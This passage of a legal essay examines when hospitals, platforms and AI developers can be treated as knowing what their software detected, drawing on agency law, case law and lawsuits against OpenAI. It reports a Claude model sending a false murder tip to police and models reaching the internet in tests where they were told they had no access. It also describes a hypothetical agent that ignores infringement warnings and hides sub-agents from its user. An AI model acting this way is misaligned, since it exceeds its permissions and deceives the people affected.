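Under current American law, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, an AI system is property. It has no rights or duties, and nobody can sue it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that expressly deny personhood to AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. So even if the second agent knew of the danger in every philosophical sense, agency law would not impute its knowledge to the hospital.

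English law has a similar gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on AI harms in July 2026. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the Taskforce's reasoning that this requires another legal person who is liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. A patient suing a hospital would not necessarily lose, because the hospital may still owe patients duties of its own that it cannot delegate. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

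The law might still be able to attribute a program's information to its user. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet their masters could be liable for business the slaves did. A master was liable in full if the slave acted on his orders, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave was managing a fund the master had set aside. In Connecticut today, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knows its terms. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates whether an AI system is a person from how to attribute its conduct. It proposes letting courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without giving the system any rights.

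The more serious objection is practical. A fine costs a company's shareholders money, and they can replace the managers. A model has no money, and a penalty would affect its behaviour only if people decided to retrain or restrict it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for machines could shield the people behind them. (This is the same Diamantis who proposed the test based on effort and obviousness.)

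Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay him about $812.

Blaming the model could shield the people who built or used it from responsibility, which is a strong reason not to blame it in their place. That risk doesn't justify denying that the model had the information. It also doesn't count against imputing the model's information to the hospital, because doing so would make the hospital easier to sue.

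### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid asking what a program knows. In their view, AI programs have no intentions of the human kind, so a rule that requires a guilty mind could make companies immune whenever they use software instead of staff. They propose that courts could presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where liability would require a human defendant to have knowledge or be reckless, they propose asking instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

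In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia court asked whether OpenAI was aware that a particular statement was probably false. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the chatbot as a product that might be defective, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing for false accusations. For the hospital, they would ask whether a reasonable operator would have let two agents handle charts and orders without a check for interactions, and the contents of the second agent's activations would hardly matter.

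They justify the lower standard by noting that the law has state-of-mind requirements largely to protect human liberty, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop saying or doing useful things. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of punishment cannot deter it.

But Ayres and Balkin insist that humans are always the real parties in interest. If so, the people who pay or go to prison are humans, and they *can* be frightened. This matters little in a claim for compensation, where negligence is usually enough, but a great deal under a statute that punishes only those who act knowingly, because an engineer could then be convicted for careless design. Critics of aggregation make the same complaint.

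A program's behaviour can also be used as evidence about people. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how a system pursues goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has, and use the findings to trace fault to its developers and users. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores. They give a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant a score of about 3.0, high enough to call for a lawyer's approval of important clauses. Nobody has validated the scores yet. Although a high foresight score would not show that a system had noticed the danger to a particular patient, it would give the hospital a reason to supervise the system more closely.

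### What lawmakers have done

In California civil cases, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. Assembly Bill 316 created this rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The ban was a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which that defence had succeeded.

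TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defendants can also present evidence that others were partly at fault. If the patient sued in California, the hospital could not simply blame the assistant, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the error or that the developer should share the blame. The law does not impute the assistant's information to the hospital, and the patient would still have to prove every element of her claim.

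The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, addresses knowledge more directly in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals. It considers a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system starts making false statements after learning that they persuade more investors to sign agreements. No employee checks the messages or knows about them. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly can be a crime, but the Law Commission asks whether a relevant *person* knew, not whether the AI did. The company might be reckless if it was aware that the system could send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. If a prosecutor could prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody would be criminally liable.

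The paper then considers giving some AI systems legal personality. This might fill such gaps and encourage innovation, but it could create "liability shields", and somebody would have to arrange for the systems to hold money. The Commission doubted that any system was advanced enough to warrant it. Legal personality would also leave hard questions open, such as whether to compare an AI system with a reasonable professional when it is better at some tasks and worse at others.

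The Taskforce's 2026 statement likewise bases liability for deceit on the state of mind of the human or company. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person is liable for an AI system's false statement only if they knew enough about what it would say and intended others to rely on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.

A newer proposal would make knowledge less important for injured consumers. In October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on *Product liability*, which runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes to count AI systems as products, including those supplied online. Producers are already liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. If Parliament adopted the change, a patient in England could sue the assistant's producer without showing that any person or machine knew of the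 danger. She would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused her bleeding, though the Commission would let courts presume a defect where the evidence was exceptionally difficult to obtain.

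## Should the organisation running the system be said to know?

The patient or a prosecutor can take the hospital to court, but not an AI agent, even if the second agent noticed the danger. The hospital chose the assistant, decided what each agent would see, and gave the agents work its staff would otherwise have done. A court could therefore set aside whether the software knew of the danger and ask whether the hospital should count as knowing what its software contains.

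### Handing the thinking to software

Diamantis has developed this argument furthest. *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* starts from respondeat superior. Software is not an employee and in his view has no mental states, so when software causes the harm there is nothing to impute to the corporation. In one of his examples, a bank's trading program buys shares on the basis of confidential information. If a human trader had done that, the bank would have knowingly traded on inside information. If no employee knew what the program was using, there is no knowledge to impute to the bank, although the trades look the same from outside.

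Diamantis expects companies to escape more and more liability as they automate, whether or not they mean to. He also thinks the law encourages them to automate too early. Safe software takes years to build and test, and a company that skips some of that work risks less than one that puts badly trained people in the same job.

If an employee designed the program to break the law, the organisation can be held liable through respondeat superior as usual. More often, no employee did, and a programmer's carelessness proves only negligence or recklessness, which is not enough when the statute requires knowledge.

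Diamantis's solution in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) draws on Clark and Chalmers's theory of extended cognition, which Perrier later used. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, much as somebody else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. Diamantis concludes that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers.

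The word "sometimes" matters because his rule covers only algorithms used in an employee's role. A company using such an algorithm should have the same mental states as a company that behaves the same way using employees. A file that does no employee's job would not qualify merely because it is on a server. The rule also doesn't require "robot minds", which he dismisses as science fiction, because the knower is the company, not the program.

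Diamantis later considered whose algorithm it is. As Brady explains in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Diamantis's "labor model" treats an algorithm as a company's employee when the company substantially benefits from it and substantially controls it. The hospital clearly benefits from the medication assistant, but it shares control with the developer. The hospital writes the agents' instructions and decides which records they receive, while the developer trained the model and can change it.

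### Replacing the agents with clerks

The easiest way to apply the rule is to imagine people doing the software's jobs. In the stored version, one clerk reads only charts and another handles only orders. Neither knows of the danger, so under respondeat superior the hospital doesn't either, and the result is the same when software replaces the clerks. Brady would treat AI as part of the "corporate collective" whose knowledge courts add up. The hospital would then count as knowing of the danger, but all the objections to aggregation would apply again.

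In the combined version, a single clerk who has studied pharmacology sees both drugs and confirms the order. As with the agent, her behaviour does not reveal whether she noticed the interaction, so a rule that compares patterns of behaviour cannot determine which state of mind to attribute to the hospital. Such patterns are more informative in Diamantis's own examples, which involve software that lends, trades or sets prices. A clerk could easily miss a drug interaction, but a run of perfectly timed share purchases is hard to explain unless the buyer was using the confidential information.

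Diamantis's rule gives a clear answer in the flagged version. Suppose a human screener marks the order as dangerous and puts the form in a tray that nobody empties. She is aware of the risk, and respondeat superior imputes her awareness to the hospital. If a monitor does her job instead, the rule treats the hospital as equally aware, even though nobody there knew of the risk. Diamantis disagrees here with courts that require a person to have known.

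Scholars disagree about how much the law needs such a rule. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks that harms nobody has to answer for are "possible but likely rare", because lawyers can generally trace them to a company's failures in design, testing, warning or supervision. But he concedes two gaps in liability, including the one Diamantis worries about, where an offence requires knowledge or intent that nobody behind the AI had. They disagree mainly about how large that gap is. Diamantis wrote that automation would free companies from "most" civil and criminal liability, which seems too strong, since negligence claims would survive.

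Petrin would rather hold the enterprise as a whole to an objective standard of care. He cites American decisions that accept "collective scienter", but the idea is unsettled, and courts in SAIC's case and others have refused to accept it. Under his approach the patient would often receive compensation, but it would not help a prosecutor who has to prove that the defendant acted "knowingly".

### The programmer's state of mind

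In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software had made contracts overnight with nobody watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine's staff changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to that software, which then lost access to prices on other exchanges.

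Six days later, with few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's system calculated that two customers could not cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, another trading firm, whose software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

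Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were making a mistake. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, rejected this. He held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, because B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and did only what its programmer had set it to do.

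That was Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, who had set the price of 10 bitcoin well before the trades. The question was whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and whether he meant to take advantage. The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen wanted the software to have a price to work with when the market was empty, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this, so B2C2 lacked the knowledge that Quoine needed to prove. They also thought the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract, which was a separate obstacle for Quoine.

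A language model fits this reasoning badly, partly because it can give different answers to the same question, but mainly because nobody chose the answer it gave. Boonen typed in a price, whereas nobody at the hospital or the developer decided that the assistant should confirm fluconazole for a patient on warfarin. A court that looks only for a programmer who had this answer in mind will usually find no one.

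Another part of the ruling applies better here. The majority counted knowledge acquired after the programming, up to the moment of the contract, so a company can't leave faulty software running to exploit an error it has since discovered. It also said the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake, as long as he knew that type of mistake was possible. A hospital manager who learned in March that the two agents did not share drug lists, and left them running until a patient bled in June, would have known of the type of danger. The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* was stricter and required awareness that a particular statement was probably false.

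Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made no sense to ask what Boonen had foreseen, since nobody could have predicted these trades. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought. B2C2's own staff showed the answer when they saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them should not have to live with results that anyone would recognise as an error.

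His test, like Dalton's in the trucking case, relies on an imagined person who has all the information. Under it, the hospital would have knowledge in every version, because any pharmacist shown the chart and the order would see the danger. But Mance wanted to cancel trades that were still easy to reverse, and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. He was not blaming B2C2 for what it failed to notice overnight. Using his test to punish the hospital would be quite different, and would rely on hindsight.

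### Indexing every file without knowing what is in it

European judges have considered companies whose software processes everything their users upload. Under EU law, a company that stores other people's content can be liable for illegal material only if it has actual knowledge of it or is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The music producer Frank Peterson sued YouTube and Google over recordings that users had posted, and in a parallel case the publisher Elsevier sued Cyando, which ran a file-hosting service.

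YouTube's software processed every video to index it, make it searchable and recommend it to users who might like it. In *Judgment in Joined Cases C-682/18 YouTube, C-683/18 Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless held that these functions alone did not give a platform knowledge of specific illegal content.

A platform can become aware in other ways, for example through its own investigation or a complaint. The complaint has to be specific enough for the platform to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Once the platform is aware of the facts, the test is whether a diligent business would have recognised the illegality. Like Dora, the property agent who saw the sawdust, the platform has to draw the obvious conclusion from what it has seen, but it has no general duty to search for illegal content.

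The Court required specific knowledge before a platform could lose its protection as a host, but in the same judgment it set a lower bar for finding that the platform itself infringes copyright. A platform can infringe if it knows or ought to know, in a general sense, that users are sharing protected works illegally, and fails to adopt the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would use.

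The judges were partly protecting free expression. EU law forbids governments to make platforms monitor everything they store, and a rule that platforms know whatever they store would have much the same effect. A hospital can't rely on that reason, because it is supposed to check its patients' prescriptions. The judgment does not settle what happens when a company's software marks one file as illegal and nobody looks at the result. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced the provisions on hosting but keeps this basic rule.

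### Tumbler Ridge: an account OpenAI had banned

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

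OpenAI has confirmed those facts. The families' complaints also allege that OpenAI staff reviewed the conversations and urged the company to call the police. This is the most important allegation about knowledge, because software can flag and ban an account without anyone reading the conversations.

If the allegation is true, the staff were aware of a risk, and respondeat superior imputes their awareness to OpenAI. The case then belongs to the read stage and needs no theory about machines. The staff's knowledge may still have been limited, since they could believe in June that a user was dangerous without knowing that she would attack a school eight months later.

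Showing that OpenAI knew something also doesn't show that it had a duty to act. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues both that it could not have known the gunman's plans and that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Proof that staff had read the Tumbler Ridge conversations would rebut a claim that OpenAI could not have known about them, but it would not establish a duty to warn.

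The second account raises the question of whether to combine what a company's separate records show. OpenAI had one set of records about a user it had banned and another about a user who was still talking to ChatGPT. If nobody connected them before the attack, a court that added up the company's information could find that OpenAI knew a banned and possibly violent user was back, while a court that required one person to have known would consider only what each employee had seen.

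The litigation is still at an early stage. After witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new suits, the premier of British Columbia blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued too, and its attorney general complained that the company would not share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

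On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, but withheld conversations about weapons and explosives. She ruled only on public access, not on fault. The logs should show what the shooter wrote and how ChatGPT answered. The families will need OpenAI's internal messages or staff testimony to show who at the company read what the shooter wrote.

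### Raine: scores on hundreds of messages

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* relies heavily on automated scores. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents say no safety system cut off the conversations.

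If the figures are right, the information was flagged, and the parents don't need to show that an employee read it. The weekly rise is important because a single alarming message might be a song lyric or homework. Spotting the trend would have required adding up the scores, which would have been nearly effortless because they all concerned one user. Under Diamantis's effort and obviousness test, the remaining question would be whether most comparable companies had such a check.

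These are allegations, and no court has made findings about what the scores were or who could see them. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

The parents can win without proving knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Knowledge would matter more for punitive damages. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff who relies on conscious disregard of people's safety must trace it to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. An unread score would not be enough for this, but evidence that a senior manager knew the system was producing such scores and decided not to act on them might be.

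The complaint makes roughly that kind of allegation. It alleges that OpenAI used its technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. The parents could prove that people made this choice without persuading a court that a score is a form of knowledge.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, MLex reports in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still pursuing the cases on 1 December,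 when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

### A false tip in the logs

In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The police site had marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

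For those two months, Anthropic had a record of what the model had done, but nobody had noticed it. This account comes from the company itself, unlike the claims against OpenAI, so there is little doubt that the tip was sent. No court has considered what Anthropic knew.

Under Pennsylvania law, a person commits a crime by pretending to give the police information about an offence while knowing that they have none. Under respondeat superior, the company did not knowingly send the tip if no employee knew about it when the model sent it. Finding the record in September would not change that, but the later knowledge is relevant to the company's failure to tell the police sooner. Under Diamantis's rule, a court would ask what it would conclude if an employee doing the same job had invented the tip, and that employee would have known it was false.

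Whether stored logs should count as constructive knowledge depends on how easily the company could have found the entry and whether it had reason to look. Some idea of the effort comes from a separate group of incidents, in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests where they had been told they had no access. Anthropic dates the earliest to April. It found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, SecurityWeek reports, but the review missed a batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it.

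Anthropic carried out a search on that scale, so it was feasible, but the search did not find everything. German courts would ask what reason the company had to search earlier. Finding the first incident would be a good reason to look for others. It is harder to say that Anthropic should have searched for a false murder tip before anyone suspected that its models might send one.

### What the hospital knows at each stage

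The table applies the main tests to the warfarin patient. "Yes" means the hospital would count as knowing that this order put her at risk, but not as knowing that she would bleed.

| Test | Stored | Combined | Flagged | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | No | No | No | Yes |
| Collective knowledge, permissive reading | Yes, because the staff know all the pieces between them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
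| Effort and obviousness | If nearly all similar hospitals would catch it cheaply | The same | The same, and an easily found flag reduces the effort | Yes |
| Extended corporate mind | No | Unclear | Yes, if the monitor does a screener's job | Yes |
| Programmer's state of mind (*Quoine* majority) | Only if those who built or ran the system knew it would miss such orders | The same | The same | Yes, by ordinary imputation |
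| Reasonable observer (Mance) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific awareness (*YouTube and Cyando*) | No | No | Undecided | Yes |

Several of these tests come from contract or copyright law, and no court has applied them to a hospital's software. The tests all agree about the read version. The combined version is the most interesting philosophically, but no test in the table gives a firm "yes" there without also giving one in the stored version, because none treats joining the facts inside a model as the moment an organisation learns something.

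The real choice is about the flagged version, where the argument for saying that the hospital knew is stronger than at either earlier stage. The hospital decided that this kind of danger was worth detecting, the monitor identified this order, and the result went to a place where staff were supposed to look. YouTube's indexing had none of those features. If the hospital had paid a person to do the same screening, nobody would doubt that it was aware of the risk.

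That conclusion depends on how reliable the flags are. If nearly all the flags in the queue are false alarms, staff learn little from a high score, and a human screener who flagged orders so freely would not be aware of much either. The hospital might then be negligent for relying on a poor monitor, which is a different complaint from saying that it knew. A court would need to see how often the flags were right, how quickly staff normally opened them, and who decided how many people to assign to the queue.

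It would also matter who ran the monitor. If the developer ran it on its own servers and never shared the scores, then only the developer, not the hospital, could have neglected to review them.

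## Should developers who can inspect the model be said to know?

Unlike the hospital, the developer of the hospital's model can usually inspect the model's internals, but the developer knows nothing about the patient. A court deciding whether to treat the developer as knowing of her danger would have to ask what the developer could learn from such an inspection, and whether anyone could expect it to carry one out.

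### Foresight in the weights and in the logs

Mukherjee and Chang make the fullest argument for charging developers with knowledge. As part of their Operational Agency framework, they argue that a developer can't call a harm unforeseeable if its own system could have predicted it.

They look for this foresight in "embedded knowledge", meaning whatever the model absorbed from its training data, and in the risk assessments the system produces as it runs, such as confidence scores and logged warnings.

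Mukherjee and Chang's running example is an invented agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy proprietary and copyrighted material in bulk. Suppose the developer's testers had reported that the system kept choosing infringing sources as the quickest route to its goal. Suppose also that the logs contained warnings that a source was probably infringing, each followed by a note that the system was going ahead because its objective took priority. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge of the infringement. The software never disclosed the other agents to the user, who would bear little of the blame.

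They insist that this is not strict liability, because a developer is not at fault for a risk that neither its own reasonable inquiry nor the system's predictions had identified. But under their standard, the better a system predicts harm, the more its developer has to monitor and act on.

### Asbestos dust and broken radios

Mukherjee and Chang rely on older law about products and equipment. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969 and often finished the day covered in asbestos dust. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed that it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

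In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge Wisdom of the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict against makers of asbestos insulation. One expert had testified that dozens of articles about asbestos and its effects on people appeared before 1935. Wisdom held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". They must at least keep up with the science, and the law presumes that they know its findings. They must also test their products, and none of these companies had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who installed it.

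The second support is comment m to section 2 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on products liability. As Mukherjee and Chang quote it, the comment charges a seller with knowledge of "what reasonable testing would reveal".

The third is a case about two tugboats, the Montrose and the Hooper. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows on the same coast had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater after receiving the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. Neither tug received either forecast, because their owner had not supplied radios and the masters' own sets on board were broken.

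In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for not carrying radios, although only one company on their coast supplied them. He reasoned that a good set was cheap and fairly reliable, and that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Hand's standard is stricter than Diamantis's test based on effort and obviousness, which excuses every company if most of them have neglected the same easy check.

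Mukherjee and Chang think an AI developer is in a weaker position than the tug owner, because the tug owner never acquired the means of learning about the storm, while the developer already has the warnings and ignores them. That is true of a warning in a log, but a pattern in activations that nobody scanned is closer to the forecast, which the weather bureau broadcast to every ship within a few hundred miles, including those without a working radio.

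None of this law establishes that anyone knew something in the ordinary sense. Judge Hand found the tugs unfit for the voyage because they lacked radios, but he did not suggest that their masters knew about the gale. Judge Wisdom said that strict liability and negligence apply essentially the same standard in failure-to-warn cases. The cases therefore support finding constructive knowledge in a claim for compensation, but not convicting someone of acting knowingly.

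### What the training data would make a developer know

Mukherjee and Chang call training a model "functionally a form of research" and conclude that a developer should answer for the risks described in the model's training data. They concede that courts would still have to work out how far this responsibility extends.

The idea that developers know whatever their model contains goes much too far if taken literally. A model trained on a large share of the internet has absorbed almost every published hazard, so its developer would know about nearly all of them, even before a court considered what those facts imply together. Massachusetts courts once applied a similar rule on a smaller scale. They judged a product warning by what a seller fully aware of the risks would have written, whatever the actual seller knew. They later abandoned that rule and now excuse a seller who could not reasonably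 have foreseen the risk or discovered it by reasonable testing.

The comparison with Borel's case also fails because doctors had published research on asbestos, the product the manufacturers sold. The research in the model's training data is about warfarin and fluconazole, which the developer doesn't sell. The developer's product, the model, is dangerous because it can confirm an order for both drugs without a warning, and no article written before the model existed could have reported that.

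Published research is also often wrong. Wisdom describes a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes 10 to 20 years or more to appear. A model trained on the research of that period would have learned both the warnings and the reassurance, and a court could not easily say which its developer knew.

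Attributing a model's embedded knowledge to its developer adds nothing for familiar hazards, because the expert standard already requires the developer to know about them. A company that sells a tool for checking prescriptions, for example, has to know basic pharmacology whatever is in the tool's training data. The attribution would change the outcome only for hazards that an expert in the field would not know about, and those are the cases where blaming the developer is hardest to justify.

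It is more reasonable to claim only that engineers who choose a database of drug interactions to train a medical model know that interactions matter for the product they are building. But this is knowledge the engineers actually have, and a lawyer could prove it from their emails without mentioning the model's weights.

### A warning with a date on it

A logged risk score avoids most of these problems. It concerns one event, it has a date, and a lawyer can demand it from the developer. It also existed before the harm, so a court that relies on it is not using hindsight.

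Mukherjee and Chang compare such logs to a company's internal documents. In 1981 a California court relied on Ford's cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about the risks of the Pinto's fuel system. The comparison is only partly apt, because people at Ford wrote those analyses and therefore knew what they contained, while software writes the logs. A score in a log proves that the developer could have read a warning, but somebody still has to prove that a person read it.

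One of their own case studies shows how easily this argument can be extended. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car's sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

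Mukherjee and Chang call Cruise's constructive knowledge of this failure "undeniable", because its later investigation and recall confirmed the fault. But an investigation after the accident cannot show what the company should have found beforehand. The software also misinterpreted its sensor data and logged no warning that somebody was under the car. Their better evidence is that two competitors, Waymo and Mobileye, had published designs in which a car stops safely after a collision. This is Hand's argument about the radios, and it doesn't require that Cruise or its car knew anything.

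The same distinction would apply to the warfarin patient's case. If the developer's monitor had given her order a high score, that would be strong evidence that the developer could have learned of her danger. In the combined version of the example, there is only an unread pattern in the activations, and her lawyers would have to argue that the developer should have been looking for it.

### Able to look, having looked, having seen

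"The developer had access" can mean that it could run a test, that it ran the test but nobody opened the results, or that an employee saw the results. American medical device rules use the first and third of these meanings, for different purposes.

Under *Medical Device Reporting* (2024), a company becomes aware of a reportable event only when one of its employees has acquired information that reasonably suggests the event happened. Once a manufacturer has to report, it must include everything "reasonably known" to it, which under the eCFR includes anything it can obtain "by analysis, testing, or other evaluation of the device". The ability to test a device therefore affects what the manufacturer must include in a report, but doesn't by itself create the duty to report.

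This is about as close as existing law comes to imputing knowledge because of interpretability access. It applies only to regulated devices, and whether the medication assistant is one would depend on what it does and how its makers market it. If it is, and the developer counts as its manufacturer, the developer's report would have to include what a feasible scan of the model would reveal.

Developers can also lose the ability to run a scan. Even if nobody saved the activations, an engineer who has the input and the exact version of the model can run the model again and get nearly the same activations. But if the developer has also deleted the input, the engineer can't reproduce the activations to scan them.

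What developers can learn by inspecting a model also depends on their methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe two: researchers can break a network into components and work out what each one does, or they can start from a concept and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it. A developer worried about drug interactions can do the second, for example by training a probe. Finding a danger that nobody has thought of requires something closer to the first, and in January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field was still far from meeting most of its practical goals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that the problem of showing that a model has no dangerous mechanisms remains largely unsolved, even when the model's weights are public. So "reasonable testing" can't yet mean finding everything the model contains.

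Often the developer doesn't need to look inside the model. It could invent a thousand patients on warfarin, order fluconazole for each, and count how often the model confirms the order without a warning. The hospital could run the same test. Inspecting the activations might then help explain the failures. If a pattern for dangerous interactions appears and the model still gives no warning, the developer might set an alarm to go off whenever the pattern appears. If there is no such pattern, the model may need more training or a link to a drug database. How far the developer should trust such a reading depends on the measured accuracy of the probe used to detect the pattern.

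The middle case, in which the developer ran the test but nobody looked at the result, depends on why the developer ran it. A safety monitor exists so that somebody can act on its scores. But suppose a research team at the developer tries a new probe on a sample of old traffic and saves 100,000 scores in a spreadsheet to calculate an average. The warfarin order may be in row 61,204. The information is as retrievable as it would be in a monitor's queue, but nobody had promised to check individual rows, so the case for saying that the developer knew about this patient is much weaker.

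### Knowing the failure rate without knowing the patient

A developer that tests its model on invented patients learns how often the model fails, but not which real patients are in danger. Courts have long dealt with this kind of knowledge, because makers of drugs and vaccines often know how many people a product will harm without knowing who they are.

Wisdom discusses one such case, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*. A company sold polio vaccine without warning that about one person in a million would catch polio from it, and argued that the risk was trivial. The court held that the company had to warn people anyway, because people should have a real choice about a risk of death or major disability. The company had this duty even without knowing which people would catch polio.

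The FDA (2016), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, takes a similar view. Under its rule, a device manufacturer can become aware from "any trend analysis" that it must act to prevent serious harm. It then has five working days to report.

Statistical knowledge fits the criminal law less well. Suppose tests show that the model misses 2% of dangerous drug combinations, and that its hospital customers order 50,000 such combinations a year. The model will miss about 1,000 of them. If each miss has a 1% chance of causing a serious bleed, and the cases are independent, then:

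chance of at least one serious bleed = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The developer is practically certain that somebody will bleed, and practical certainty is the Model Penal Code's test for knowing a result. A hospital that orders 1,000 of these combinations a year would expect 20 misses and have only about an 18% chance of at least one serious bleed. The failure rate is the same, yet only the developer would "know" that its product will injure someone, simply because it has more customers.

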